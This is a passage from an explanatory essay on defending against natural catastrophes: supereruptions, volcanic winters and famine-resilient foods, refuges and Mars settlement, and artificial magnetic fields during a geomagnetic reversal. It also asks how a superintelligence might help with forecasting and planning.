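No one has recorded the lead-up to a supereruption with instruments. Cassidy and colleagues list what remains unknown as a result, including which volcanoes can produce a supereruption, what kind of unrest precedes it and how long that unrest lasts. When a volcano does become restless, scientists can't predict how large the eruption will be. The ground at Long Valley has risen and shaken for decades without an eruption.

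Machine learning has helped most at volcanoes that erupt often. Programs trained on seismic records can recognise patterns in the hours or days before some eruptions, and others search satellite radar images for swelling ground at hundreds of volcanoes. Both are useful for evacuations, but there are no recordings of a supereruption to train on. A superintelligence could combine models of magma with records from smaller volcanoes and might notice warning signs that people had missed, but it would have trouble telling whether they applied to a reservoir a thousand times larger.

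Even a vague forecast could help with prevention. A 20% chance of a supereruption within a century would be over a thousand times the long-run average for Yellowstone. That would be a good reason to start drilling, though it would hardly justify evacuating a region for a hundred years.

Better forecasts probably require direct measurements. Surface instruments record how fast seismic waves travel or how well the rock conducts electricity. Scientists infer the melt, gas and temperature from these readings, but different mixtures can produce similar ones. Only drilling into magma can directly reveal its pressure and gas content, or how it reacts to cold water nearby.

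In 2009, drillers searching for geothermal energy at Iceland's Krafla volcano unexpectedly hit magma. The Krafla Magma Testbed, an international project, plans to return to the same magma body and install instruments in and around it. Cassidy and colleagues report that experts considered the risks acceptable, given close monitoring and evacuation plans. The results should reduce uncertainty about cracking and gas release, although Krafla's small magma body may behave differently from a huge, crystal-rich reservoir.

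### The limit over years, centuries and millennia

If people have only a few years, they cannot prevent the eruption by cooling the magma, because they would need millions of wells and would have too little time and material to drill them. A superintelligence could design faster drills, but the rock between the wells would still take a decade or so to cool, and rapid cooling might set off the eruption. Adding weight is the only option on Denkenberger and Blair's list that could plausibly be done in about a year, and it might gain very little once the pressure was rising quickly. People would have to rely mainly on protection, such as evacuation and food supplies.

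Given a century or more, materials become the main limit. Cooling the 1,000-cubic-kilometre example would take about 79,000 deep wells. The world's drilling industry drills nearly that many wells in a year, but these would be far harder to drill. Machines that built more drills could overcome this limit. Engineers would also need to know how to crack the hot rock and let the gas out safely. A superintelligence could contribute most by planning this work, provided that it had measurements from real magma. But people would probably have to start before the volcano showed any alarming signs, and they would have to choose among several candidates, including Toba, Long Valley and Taupō in New Zealand.

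Neither the drilling nor the energy would be a serious obstacle if the work were spread over several millennia. A sheet of magma one kilometre thick would solidify by itself in about 8,000 years if no new heat arrived. The main task would therefore be to remove heat faster than basalt brought it in, and a few hundred stations might be enough to do that.

The difficulty with the JPL plan would be keeping its stations running. In 1919, an eruption through the crater lake of Kelud, a volcano in Indonesia, killed over 5,000 people. Engineers then dug tunnels, finished in 1926, that drained most of the lake. The tunnels greatly reduced the mudflows in the next eruption, in 1951, but that eruption also blocked the tunnels and deepened the crater. The lake refilled, and mudflows killed 300 people in 1966. The JPL plan would need maintenance for about 2,000 times as long as those tunnels lasted,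 so a superintelligence might help more by keeping the stations in repair than by designing better drills.

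## Could people survive a catastrophe that cannot be stopped?

If engineers can't stop an eruption or deflect an asteroid in time, people can still try to protect themselves from the consequences. Outside the region that the event destroys, the main danger is hunger, because both events can dim sunlight around the world for years, and crops fail long before people freeze.

### How an eruption or impact dims sunlight

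Rain washes most smoke and dust out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins 10 to 17 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so fine particles that get there stay much longer.

Volcanoes dim sunlight mainly by releasing sulphur dioxide. Over several weeks in the stratosphere, this gas turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, called sulphate, which reflect sunlight back into space. Most of the droplets fall out within a few years. Volcanic ash falls out sooner because its grains are heavier.

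Soot from large fires absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which carries it higher, so it can stay in the atmosphere for more than ten years. A large asteroid impact can produce soot, rock dust and sulphate, in proportions that depend on the rock and vegetation where the asteroid lands. Coarse dust falls within days or months, but the finest grains could remain for years.

The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by roughly 0.3 °C. Tambora, in Indonesia, had a larger eruption in 1815. Crops failed as far away as New England the following summer, according to Open Philanthropy's *Large Volcanic Eruptions* (2013).

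### Do super-eruptions cool the planet as much as people once thought?

The eruption of Toba, about 74,000 years ago, released between 70 and 6,600 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Even climate models that assume similar amounts produce estimates of cooling from 2 °C to more than 8 °C. McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, attribute most of this difference to the size of the sulphate droplets that form from the gas.

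A given mass of sulphate blocks less sunlight if it forms fewer, larger droplets, because their total cross-section is smaller. Droplet size has less effect on how much of the Earth's outgoing heat the sulphate traps. At a radius of about 2 micrometres, the cooling from blocked sunlight and the warming from trapped heat cancel, and larger droplets would warm the planet.

McGraw and colleagues estimate the radius r, in micrometres, from the mass M of sulphur dioxide, in millions of tonnes:

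r = 0.55 × (M/18)^k.

The formula starts from Pinatubo's values. If all the extra sulphur forms new droplets of the same size, k is 0. If it all condenses onto the same number of droplets, k is 1/3, because a droplet's mass grows with the cube of its radius. For 2,000 million tonnes, the radius could be between 0.55 and 2.6 micrometres. In the climate model, this range produces anything from 11 °C of cooling to 2 °C of warming.

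To narrow the range, they used the 1257 eruption of Samalas, in Indonesia, which released about 120 million tonnes. Tree rings suggest that summers on northern land cooled by about 1 °C afterwards, which is consistent with fairly large droplets. When they extended the trend from Pinatubo through Samalas to larger eruptions, cooling peaked at around 200 million tonnes and then weakened. They conclude that global cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5 °C, however large the eruption, and very unlikely to exceed 5 °C.

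This is a long extrapolation, since 2,000 million tonnes is about 17 times what Samalas released. The climate simulations also did not account for large droplets falling faster. None of the models that calculate droplet growth reached 2 micrometres, although one came close, so the warming result is doubtful. The limit on cooling has better support. McGraw and colleagues ran a model that does calculate droplet growth and found a k of about 1/4, at which the cooling levels off at around 300 million tonnes.

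The evidence from Toba also counts against a severe worldwide winter. Archaeologists have found that people went on living at sites in northern India and South Africa after the eruption, which some researchers once thought had nearly wiped out humanity. Sediments from Lake Malawi, in East Africa, show little change. The Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *New Study Challenges ‘Volcanic Winter’ Theory After Ancient Toba Eruption* (2025) reports that ash layers at Jwalapuram, in India, point to several years of hotter, drier weather.

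These sites may have cooled less than the global average. Simulations described by the University of Cambridge show the Northern Hemisphere cooling by at least 4 °C, and by up to 10 °C in places, while the Southern Hemisphere probably cooled by less than 4 °C. McGraw and colleagues' simulations differ on which regions were sheltered from the cooling, which suggests that a handful of sites can't establish the global average.

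Human survival after the Toba eruption is also weak evidence about how people would fare in a modern famine. A small band of hunter-gatherers could move or change its diet, but eight billion people now depend on harvests, and a few cold weeks at the wrong time can ruin a crop.

### Food stocks in calories and months

The most detailed estimates of how people could respond come from research on nuclear war. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues modelled the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot from burning cities. In their model, croplands are 16 °C colder on average by the end of the second year, and world crop production falls by 89%. A supervolcanic eruption would probably have milder and shorter effects, so the scenario is best treated as a severe test of whether people could survive one.

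The model's minimum diet is 2,100 kilocalories per person a day. At 4 kilocalories per gram, the 7.7 billion people alive in 2020 would need about 4 million tonnes of dry food a day. World stocks in May are about 1.5 billion tonnes by the same measure, enough for 12 months. If people wasted a quarter of it, as they do now, it would last nine months. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) uses an older estimate of around six months.

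In a normal year, farmers grow about 3.9 billion tonnes of crops, 2.6 times the minimum that people need. Over half becomes animal feed or biofuel. If people ate the whole harvest, wasted little and shared it across borders, the world could lose about 60% of it and still feed everyone without drawing on food stocks.

An 89% loss would leave about 430 million tonnes of food, or 29% of the minimum needed. Stocks could make up the difference for about 17 months if nobody wasted anything, but the cold would last for years.

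Rivers and colleagues found that without food trade or changes in how people use food, only 15% of the world's food needs could be met. The table shows how much better people could do. Each figure is the share of the population that could get the minimum diet in the worst month if everyone else got nothing.

| Measures, each added to those above | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
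| Less waste; feed and biofuel crops go to people within a year | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing over the cold years; people come before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

### Foods that could survive the cold

Resilient foods are those that people could produce in large amounts despite weak sunlight. The five kinds in the model differ greatly in how soon they could help.

| Food | Delay in the model | Possible output |
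|---|---|---|
| Seaweed | 1 month before farm building starts | 45% of world calories within a year, though people could eat only about 10% |
| Cool-tolerant crops, moved to the tropics | 10 months before yields improve | Raises the coldest year's harvest from 11% to 17% of normal |
| Simple plastic greenhouses | 2 months before building starts | About 30% of world food needs after the first year |
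| Sugar from plant fibre | 2 months before conversion starts | Depends on converting two-thirds of the world's paper mills |
| Protein from single-celled organisms | 2 months before building starts | World protein needs in 2.5 to 4.5 years |

Seaweed couldn't make up much more than a tenth of the diet, because it contains too much iodine and many people digest it poorly. Crops that tolerate cool weather include potatoes, wheat, sugar beet and rapeseed. Factories would make sugar from wood and straw by breaking down their cellulose, which people can't digest.

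The protein comes from bacteria that feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. *Methane Single Cell Protein* is the source for the timing in the table and gives an expected retail price of $3 to $5 per dry kilogram. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that the world's entire gas production could supply nearly three times humanity's calorie needs, so the speed of factory construction, rather than the gas supply, limits production.

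Other bacteria can grow on hydrogen made with electricity, turning just over 10% of the electrical energy into food. A diet of 2,100 kilocalories a day supplies about 100 watts, so producing each person's food would take about a kilowatt of electricity. Feeding eight billion people this way would take about 8 terawatts, more than twice the world's present electricity supply.

A shortage of rope would limit seaweed farming. Rivers and colleagues calculate that building the farms fast enough would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day. The world made 224 tonnes a day in 2016, so production would have to rise about 300-fold. There is already enough plastic, but too few machines to spin it into fibre and twist it into rope. Greenhouses have a similar problem, since the model allows for up to 190 million hectares of them and the world had about 1.3 million in 2019.

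Nobody has deployed any of these foods nearly as fast as would be necessary. Farmers would have to grow unfamiliar crops, perhaps without enough seed, fertiliser or pesticide. The model also leaves out war, hoarding, economic collapse and failing power grids, so Rivers and colleagues call their percentages an upper bound on survival. Most of these researchers work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity that promotes resilient foods. Independent trials would make the estimates more convincing.

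The biggest doubt is whether trade would continue. Resilient foods could feed everyone with trade, but only 68% of people without it. Governments banned food exports during far smaller shocks in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022. Even without bans, exporters may have little left to sell. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a severe loss of sunlight would cut food imports by 50 to 100% in many countries.

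### Could greenhouse gases cancel the cooling?

*Can the Artificial Release of Fluorinated Gases Offset Global Cooling* (2024) examines a more direct response. Fluorinated gases, used mainly in refrigeration, trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide, so releasing enough of them might keep the planet warm until the volcanic haze cleared.

The gas has to disappear at about the same rate as the haze, and methane lasts too long, around 12 years. Offsetting the cooling would take 200 billion tonnes of methane, about 70 years of natural gas production, and the planet would then overheat by more than 5 °C. The study therefore covers fluorinated gases that last between six months and three and a half years.

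Its test case is an eruption that releases 2 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cools the planet by more than 10 °C. A gas called C4F6 could keep the temperature within about 1 °C of normal, but people would have to release 8.25 billion tonnes of it in the first year and more over the next two. With HFC-245eb, the gas that requires the least fluorine, they would have to release 6.75 billion tonnes, all in the first year.

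That much HFC-245eb contains about 4.8 billion tonnes of fluorine. This is nearly twice the 2.5 billion tonnes or so in known mineral reserves, and nearly 700 years of world production at about 7 million tonnes a year. Seawater contains plenty of fluorine, but only about 1.3 grams per cubic metre, so extracting enough would mean processing 3.7 million cubic kilometres of water, more than the Amazon carries in 500 years. The study estimates the cost at about $24 trillion, assuming that mass production makes fluorine much cheaper.

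A superintelligence could probably design a better gas. The study describes an "ideal" compound that combines the best properties of existing ones, and its warming would match the cooling more closely. But people would still have to release 6.25 billion tonnes of it over four years, only slightly less than the 6.75 billion tonnes needed with HFC-245eb.

If McGraw and colleagues are right, the cooling would be much smaller. If the amount of HFC-245eb needed scales with the cooling, offsetting 1.5 °C would take about a billion tonnes, which is still a century of fluorine production. A stockpile might also be far too large or too small, because nobody could know the droplet size before the eruption.

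The gases could have serious side effects. They would use up hydroxyl, a molecule that cleans pollution from the lower atmosphere, and some of their breakdown products are toxic or could cause acid rain. The tropics would probably stay too cold even if the global average temperature returned to normal. The gases also would not bring back the sunlight that crops need.

### What a refuge needs

A refuge would keep a small group alive so that humanity could recover even if most people died. It would need food, water, power and medical care for perhaps ten years, then seeds, tools and enough people with the right skills to start farming again.

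Storing the food would be easy. A person needs at least about 190 kilograms of dry food a year, so 10,000 people would need about 19,000 tonnes for a decade, which would fit on one medium-sized cargo ship. If they grew hydrogen-eating bacteria for food instead, they would need about 10 megawatts of electricity. Spare parts would be harder, because pumps, filters and electronics wear out and their makers depend on suppliers all over the world.

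Whole countries might serve as refuges. García Martínez and colleagues suggest that New Zealand, Australia and Uruguay might feed their own populations even in the 150-million-tonne soot scenario, without diverting any animal feed. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that wheat would be New Zealand's best single frost-resistant crop. But New Zealand's wheat farmers rely on imported diesel, fertiliser and pesticides, so even a country with enough farmland could go hungry if shipping stopped.

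A refuge from a volcanic or impact winter would not have to be airtight, because the air outside would still be breathable. Living in a sealed refuge is much harder. In 1991, eight people began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona. Microbes in the soil used up so much oxygen that its share of the air fell from 21% to about 14%, and the operators had to pump more in.

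### Would a settlement on Mars be safer?

A settlement off Earth protects humanity from a catastrophe on Earth only if it can survive without supplies from Earth. No one has yet been to Mars. The International Space Station, a few hundred kilometres up, recycles most of its water but gets almost all its food and spare parts from Earth.

Nobody knows how many people a self-sufficient settlement would need. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX hopes to settle Mars, has suggested about a million. Even at one tonne per person, including the person, that is a million tonnes. Putting that much into low Earth orbit would take more than 300 years at the 2025 launch rate, and with the same rockets, most of the mass put into orbit would have to be propellant for the trip to Mars. Larger fleets could greatly shorten this, but the settlers would also have to make their own machines, medicines and computer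 chips.

A self-sufficient settlement on Mars would escape an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption on Earth, although asteroids hit Mars too. It would also avoid a geomagnetic reversal, but only because Mars has no global magnetic field. Without that protection, and with only a thin atmosphere, people on the surface would receive hundreds of times more cosmic radiation than people at sea level on Earth, so they would have to live under thick shielding all the time.

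A nearby gamma-ray burst that hit Earth would also hit Mars. A beam a few degrees wide is more than 100 light years across after travelling 3,000 light years, while Mars is never more than about 22 light minutes from Earth. Even settlements around the nearest stars, about four light years away, could lie in the same beam. Settlers who lived underground and grew their food indoors would not depend on an ozone layer, so they might suffer less than most people on Earth, but people in an underground refuge on Earth would have the same advantage.

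For most of these dangers, a refuge on Earth would be far cheaper than a settlement on Mars. Even after a large impact, Earth would still have air, water, normal gravity and the remains of its cities. Any technology that could keep a Mars settlement running without supplies from Earth could also support a refuge under a mountain. Mars would offer much better protection only against an event severe enough to destroy every refuge on Earth.

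### Planning before the event and intelligence after it

The most useful preparations are fairly ordinary. Setting aside about 4% of the harvest every year for ten years would add a year of minimum rations for everyone, if none of it spoiled. Rivers and colleagues estimate that research and pilot plants for resilient foods would cost $30 million to $300 million. Governments could also agree in advance to keep trading food, and store seeds and rope-making machines where they would be useful.

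After an eruption, a superintelligence could use satellite measurements of the airborne droplets to predict how cold each region would become. It could tell farmers what to plant, redesign paper mills to make sugar, and work out how to ration food. Some of this is already possible, since Rivers and colleagues used ordinary optimisation software to calculate how to divide up the world's food. Persuading governments to share it would be harder. A superintelligence might help by showing exporting countries that they could feed their own people and still have food to sell, provided they believed it.

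Better thinking would save less time in farming. The model allows two months to prepare cool-tolerant crops and eight more for them to affect yields, so even instant planning would save only two months. Nigeria might not be able to wait ten months. It has small stocks and a late growing season, so in the model without trade it runs short of food within six months, and most of the resilient foods arrive too late to help.

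## Could an artificial magnetic field replace Earth's during a reversal?

Engineers would have centuries to prepare for a geomagnetic reversal, whereas they would have to rush after an eruption. Physicists have already designed a system that could supply a tenth of Earth's present magnetic field. It is less clear that a reversal would do enough harm to justify building it.

### How the core makes the field, and how the field flips

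The field comes mainly from the outer core, a layer of liquid iron that begins about 2,900 kilometres below the surface. The iron keeps churning because heat escapes into the rock above and because the solid inner core slowly freezes, which releases lighter elements that rise. Iron conducts electricity, so its motion through a magnetic field drives electric currents, and these produce more magnetic field. ESA's *Swarm reveals growing weak spot in Earth’s magnetic field* (2025) compares the process to a bicycle dynamo. From far away, the field looks roughly like a bar magnet's, and physicists call the part that resembles a bar magnet's field the dipole.

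The core's magnetic field has no preferred polarity, because the equations that govern it still hold if the field is reversed everywhere. Patches of reversed field often form at the core's surface. If they grow, they cancel more and more of the dipole and leave a weak field with several poles. The dipole may then regrow with the opposite polarity, which is called a reversal, or with its original polarity, which is called an excursion.

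The best-studied excursion, the Laschamps, happened about 41,000 years ago. In *Wandering of the auroral oval 41,000 years ago*, Mukhopadhyay, Panovska and colleagues (2025) estimate that it lasted around 2,000 years, though most of the dipole's weakening and tilting happened within about 300. At its weakest, the dipole had about a tenth of its present strength. The same paper cites an estimate that the last full reversal, almost 780,000 years ago, took 20,000 to 30,000 years. The poles probably changed places during a much shorter part of that time.

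### Is today's weakening the start of a reversal?

The dipole is 9% weaker than it was in 1840. *Gyre-driven decay of the Earth's magnetic dipole* (2016) traces most of the loss to a planet-sized circulation in the core that carries normal field towards the equator and reversed field towards the poles. Finlay, Aubert and Gillet, who wrote the paper, expect the decline to last at least a few more decades. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Earth's magnetic poles may be about to flip again* (2026) suggests the decline may signal a reversal. If the dipole kept weakening at the same rate, it would take about 1,600 years to fall to a tenth of its present strength.

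The South Atlantic Anomaly, a region where the field is unusually weak, has also grown since 2014, by nearly half the area of continental Europe according to ESA. But the field has had similar weak spots before without reversing. The University of Liverpool's *South Atlantic Anomalies existed 8 – 11 million years ago* (2020) describes evidence from Saint Helena that the anomaly keeps coming back. *Earth's magnetic field is probably not reversing* (2018) reports a similar pattern 46,000 years ago and predicts that today's field will recover too. Nilsson, Suttie and colleagues infer from other ancient anomalies, in *Recurrent ancient geomagnetic field anomalies shed light on future evolution* (2022), that the present one will probably disappear within a few hundred years. Even after the recent losses, the dipole is probably stronger than its average over the past two million years.

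None of this amounts to a forecast, because the core can change quickly. In 2010 a broad region of iron under the Pacific switched from drifting weakly west to flowing strongly east. In *Part of Earth's core has switched directions. And nobody really knows why*, Day (2026) reports that researchers can't yet tell whether this was a brief fluctuation, part of a cycle or a lasting change. Better analysis would help only partly, because magnetised rocks in the crust hide the finer details of the core's field from instruments above them. A superintelligence might therefore be unable to predict a reversal centuries ahead, but it would hardly need to, because the dipole would take centuries to collapse and satellites would measure the decline.

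### The dispute over the Laschamps excursion

In *A Global Environmental Crisis 42,000 Years Ago*, Cooper, Turney and colleagues (2021) make the strongest claim that a weak field is dangerous. They measured radiocarbon, which cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, in ancient kauri trees preserved in New Zealand swamps, including one tree with a 1,700-year record. The radiocarbon peaked about 41,800 years ago, shortly before the poles flipped, when the field may have had as little as 6% of its present strength.

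They used the trees to date other events from that period more precisely, and found that the weak field coincided with growing glaciers in New Zealand and the Andes, a drier Australia and the extinction of many of Australia's large animals. They also linked it to the end of the Neanderthals and the appearance of cave art, and suggested that people had sheltered in caves from ultraviolet light.

Their own climate model gives this story limited support. With no magnetic field and normal solar activity, the atmosphere changed only modestly. The effects were much larger when they also assumed an exceptionally quiet Sun, which lets more cosmic rays through. Even then, ozone over middle and low latitudes fell by only about 5%. They estimate that ultraviolet light increased by 5 to 10% at higher latitudes, about as much as it does when a person climbs 500 to 1,000 metres. Many of the climate changes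 also outlasted the weak field by thousands of years, so the field could explain them only if the climate had passed some kind of tipping point.

Picin, Benazzi and colleagues dispute most of the dates and the explanation in *Comment on "A global environmental crisis 42,000 years ago"* (2021). Much of Australia's large wildlife seems to have survived until after 40,100 years ago. People in Sulawesi were painting in caves at least 45,500 years ago, before the field collapsed. Neanderthals had already survived harsher climates, and competition with modern humans is a more likely cause of their extinction. If ultraviolet light had been the problem, people in Africa should have suffered most, but archaeological and genetic records show no large effect there. The Blake excursion, about 114,000 years ago, also seems to have done no serious harm. A second published comment went further and called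 the specific claims about extinctions and culture false.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues revived part of the idea in 2025 with a better simulation of the space around the Earth. They modelled five moments of the excursion and found that the ring of auroras around the northern magnetic pole moved from the Arctic across western Eurasia to North Africa. Its diameter reached more than 8,000 kilometres, compared with less than 3,000 today. They suggest that tailored clothes and ochre, a mineral that works as a sunscreen, may have given modern humans an advantage over Neanderthals. They simulated auroras and charged particles but did not calculate how much extra ultraviolet light reached the ground. The link to clothing and ochre is based on the timing, and they call for more work to test it.

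The longer record is more reassuring. The field has reversed about 180 times in the past 83 million years, and the only mass extinction in that period followed the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Picin and colleagues note that nobody has documented mass extinctions at the frequent reversals of the past few million years.

Near the magnetic poles, field lines run almost straight down, so even today the field does little to keep cosmic rays out. Yet at sea level, people in northern Canada receive only slightly more cosmic radiation than people at the equator, because ten tonnes of air lie above every square metre of ground.

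### Satellites, power grids and aircraft

During a reversal, modern technology is more exposed than people are. Earth's field holds off the solar wind, a stream of charged particles from the Sun, at the distance where their pressures are equal. This distance varies with the cube root of the field's strength, so it shrinks by a smaller fraction than the field does.

Motojima and Yanagi (2008), in *Feasibility of Artificial Geomagnetic Field Generation by a Superconducting Ring Network*, calculate that a dipole with a tenth of its present strength would still stop the solar wind about 23,000 kilometres above the ground, compared with about 57,000 now. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that this boundary was at about 15,500 kilometres during the worst of the Laschamps excursion, when the field was far from a simple dipole. In both cases, many communication satellites, which orbit at about 36,000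 kilometres, would be outside the boundary. Satellites in low orbits would stay inside. The dipole would have to fall to about 0.2% of its present strength before the boundary reached an altitude of 1,400 kilometres.

Satellites already malfunction more often when they cross the South Atlantic Anomaly, and a weak field would spread those conditions much more widely. But a very weak field can't trap many particles, so the radiation belts that damage satellites today might largely disappear, partly offsetting the harm.

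Power grids are vulnerable to solar storms, which drive strong electric currents high in the atmosphere. These currents make the magnetic field at the ground fluctuate, which drives currents through long power lines and can overheat transformers. A storm in March 1989 left about six million people in Quebec without electricity for about nine hours. The atmospheric currents are usually strongest near the auroras, so if the auroras wandered as they did during the Laschamps, the currents would threaten grids in countries that now have little reason to prepare. Cooper and colleagues cite estimated losses of billions of dollars per day, which they think are probably too low.

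People on aircraft have less air above them to block radiation than people on the ground, and crews on polar routes receive very roughly two or three times the dose of crews near the equator. If the field collapsed, people on flights everywhere would receive something like the polar dose. Airlines could limit crews' hours, and fly lower or delay flights during solar storms. This would be expensive and inconvenient, but airlines already manage such doses on polar routes.

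### Why nobody can steer the core

Preventing a reversal would require controlling the flow of about 1.8 × 10^24 kilograms of liquid iron, almost a third of the Earth's mass. The deepest hole ever drilled goes down about 12 kilometres, less than half a percent of the way to the core. The pressure at the core's edge is over a million atmospheres, and the temperature is around 4,000 °C.

At a speed of half a millimetre per second, the flow in the whole outer core has a kinetic energy of only about 2 × 10^17 joules, which the world's energy system supplies in three or four hours. But the flow depends on differences in heat and density throughout the core, and changing those would take far more energy. Warming the outer core by one degree would take about 1.4 × 10^27 joules, over two million years of the world's energy supply.

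Small, well-timed pushes can sometimes steer a chaotic system, and a magnetic field applied from the surface could in principle push on the core. But choosing the right pushes would require a detailed picture of the core's flow, which nobody can obtain from above. Motojima and Yanagi estimate that the field of their proposed system would be only about a hundredth as strong as the natural field inside the core. They expect it to have little influence there, but say that this should be checked with simulations.

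### Twelve superconducting rings

The alternative is to leave the core alone and add a field from outside. The energy this takes is easy to estimate. A magnetic field of strength B stores B²/(2μ₀) joules in each cubic metre, where μ₀ is a constant, 4π × 10^-7 in standard units. Adding this up over all the space outside the Earth gives, for a dipole,

W = 4πa³B² / (3μ₀),

where a is the Earth's radius and B is the field at the equator, about 3 × 10^-5 tesla. The result is about 8 × 10^17 joules, or 11 hours of the world's energy supply. Since the energy depends on the square of the field, a tenth of the field needs only a hundredth of the energy, about 8 × 10^15 joules. The world supplies that much in seven minutes.

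Motojima and Yanagi, of Japan's National Institute for Fusion Science, aimed for a tenth of the present field. They chose this target by simulating the paths of fast protons from the Sun, which showed that a field of that strength reduced the number reaching the Earth by almost a factor of ten. They left the atmosphere out of the simulation because they were concerned with aircraft and the upper air rather than people on the ground.

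Their design has 12 cables running round the Earth along lines of latitude, each carrying 6.4 million amperes. The cables are superconductors, which carry current without resistance when cold enough. Each cable is 60 centimetres across, and liquid nitrogen keeps it at about −208 °C. Their institute had already operated superconducting lines totalling about 500 metres for ten years, but each cable in the new design would carry a hundred times as much current as one of those lines.

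The paper's summary gives the power requirement as 1 gigawatt, but the detailed figures show that this covers only the longest ring. Charging that ring would take 640 megawatts for 50 days, and cooling it would take about 400 megawatts for as long as it ran. If cooling scales with length, all 12 rings would need about 4 gigawatts, which is still only about a thousandth of the world's electricity.

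The rings would also store more energy than the minimum above, because they would magnetise the inside of the planet as well and create an intense field around each cable. They would hold roughly 4 × 10^16 joules in total, about half an hour of the world's energy supply. The longest ring alone would hold 2.8 × 10^15 joules, equivalent to 670 kilotons of TNT. If a section warmed up and stopped superconducting, engineers would need a safe way to drain that energy before it destroyed the cable.

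People would have to stay 2.6 kilometres away from each cable to keep within the public exposure limit for magnetic fields. Using 1,200 rings with a hundredth of the current in each would reduce the distance to 26 metres, but cooling them would take much more power.

A tenth of today's field would also be a weak replacement. The Earth still had about that much when its field was weakest during the Laschamps excursion, so in a similar excursion the rings would at best double the dipole. By the cube-root rule, that would keep the solar wind only about a quarter farther from Earth. The rings would make a bigger difference if the natural field almost vanished, which is the case Motojima and Yanagi had in mind.

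### How much superconductor the rings need

If the 12 rings are equally spaced along the Earth's axis, which fits the length given for the longest one, their total length is about 380,000 kilometres, almost the distance to the Moon. Multiplying that length by the current of 6.4 million amperes gives 2.4 × 10^15 ampere-metres, or 2.4 trillion kiloampere-metres, the unit manufacturers use to price superconductor.

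The best materials for the rings come as thin tapes, which fusion companies now buy in large amounts. World production is probably around 10,000 kilometres of tape a year. If each tape carries 150 amperes, that is 1.5 million kiloampere-metres a year, and the rings would take 1.6 million years of production. The production figure is a rough guess, but even if it were ten times too low, the rings would still take 160,000 years. The tape would also carry less current in the strong field inside the cables, which makes the shortage worse.

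| | A tenth of today's field | Today's full field |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum energy outside the Earth | 7 minutes of world supply | 11 hours of world supply |
| Superconductor | About 2.4 trillion kiloampere-metres | Over 24 trillion kiloampere-metres |
| Cost of superconductor at $10 per kiloampere-metre | $24 trillion | Over $240 trillion |

The price in the table is a long-standing industry target. *Fundamental physical and resource requirements for a Martian magnetic shield* (DuPont and Murphy, 2021) uses it for a similar project on Mars. At that price, the superconductor for the smaller system would cost about a fifth of annual world economic output.

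The raw materials are less of a problem than the factories. Motojima and Yanagi give the longest ring a mass of 15 million tonnes, so all the rings together would weigh about 140 million tonnes, less than a tenth of the world's annual steel production. The superconducting layer in a tape is only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. All the rings together would contain on the order of 100,000 tonnes of yttrium, and miners produce roughly 10,000 tonnes a year.

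A better layout on the ground would save little superconductor. For a given dipole strength, a single ring round the equator needs the least, and it would save only about 15% compared with the 12 rings. A ring in space with twice the Earth's radius would halve the amount needed, but putting some 70 million tonnes into orbit would take over 20,000 years at the 2025 launch rate. A superintelligence could do more by inventing a superconductor that is cheap to make or works without cooling, and by designing faster factories.

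### Lessons from Mars

Mars lost its global magnetic field about four billion years ago, and people who want to give the planet a thicker atmosphere have looked for ways to replace the field. DuPont and Murphy asked how small a magnet could do this, and found that the volume of superconductor falls with the cube of the loop's radius, so a compact magnet needs the most material. For a loop ten kilometres in radius, miners would have to process about a tenth of the planet to get enough bismuth, the rarest ingredient. A loop round the whole of Mars could be a wire about five centimetres thick with a mass of under a million tonnes, but making it would still require processing at least a trillion tonnes of rock.

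This supports Motojima and Yanagi's choice of rings as wide as the planet, but the Martian wire looks far too thin. DuPont and Murphy assume a field of 200 tesla at its surface, close to the limit at which the material stops superconducting. That field would exert a pressure of about 160,000 atmospheres, several times what the strongest steel could withstand. The cables designed for Earth are thicker partly because their design is more realistic, with a field of only 7.1 tesla and a pressure of about 200 atmospheres.

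Another proposal for Mars would use a ring of charged particles instead of wires. Matter ejected from one of the planet's moons would form the ring, and electromagnetic waves would drive a current round it. A similar ring around Earth could in theory avoid the shortage of superconductor, but the particles would circulate in the region where many satellites fly.

Mars also shows why Earth can do without a strong field for a while. Mars now loses hydrogen and oxygen to space at 2 to 3 kilograms per second. If Earth lost air at that rate for a 2,000-year excursion, less than a ten-millionth of its atmosphere would disappear. Losing a magnetic field takes hundreds of millions of years to matter for an atmosphere, far longer than any reversal lasts.

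### Protecting the equipment instead

People can also protect the things a weak field would expose. Grid operators can fit devices that block the currents solar storms induce, keep spare transformers, and reduce the load when a storm is coming. The clouds of solar gas that cause the worst storms usually take one to three days to reach Earth, so operators have time to act.

Protecting transformers would cost far less than building the rings. If the world has 50,000 large transformers and protecting each one costs $1 million, the total would be $50 billion, about 0.2% of the $24 trillion for superconductor. The transformer count and unit cost are only illustrative, but protecting the transformers would still be cheaper even if the total were a hundred times higher.

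Engineers already know how to build spacecraft for much harsher environments. NASA's Juno has orbited Jupiter since 2016, inside radiation belts far stronger than Earth's, with its main electronics in a titanium box whose walls are about a centimetre thick. Extra shielding adds mass and cost, but large communication satellites last only about 15 years, so their owners would replace them about twenty times during a 300-year collapse of the field and could add shielding as needed.

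The main constraint on building the rings is therefore the supply of superconductor, since a reversal leaves plenty of time and replacing the field takes little energy. It is also doubtful whether anyone needs the rings. If the present decline continued, the field would fall to a tenth of today's strength in 1,600 years. Manufacturers would have to produce about a thousand times as much superconducting tape as they do now to finish the rings in that time. They could wait a few centuries to see whether the field recovers, but if they left the work to the last hundred years, they would need about 16,000 times today's output.

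## Is any defence possible against a gamma-ray burst?

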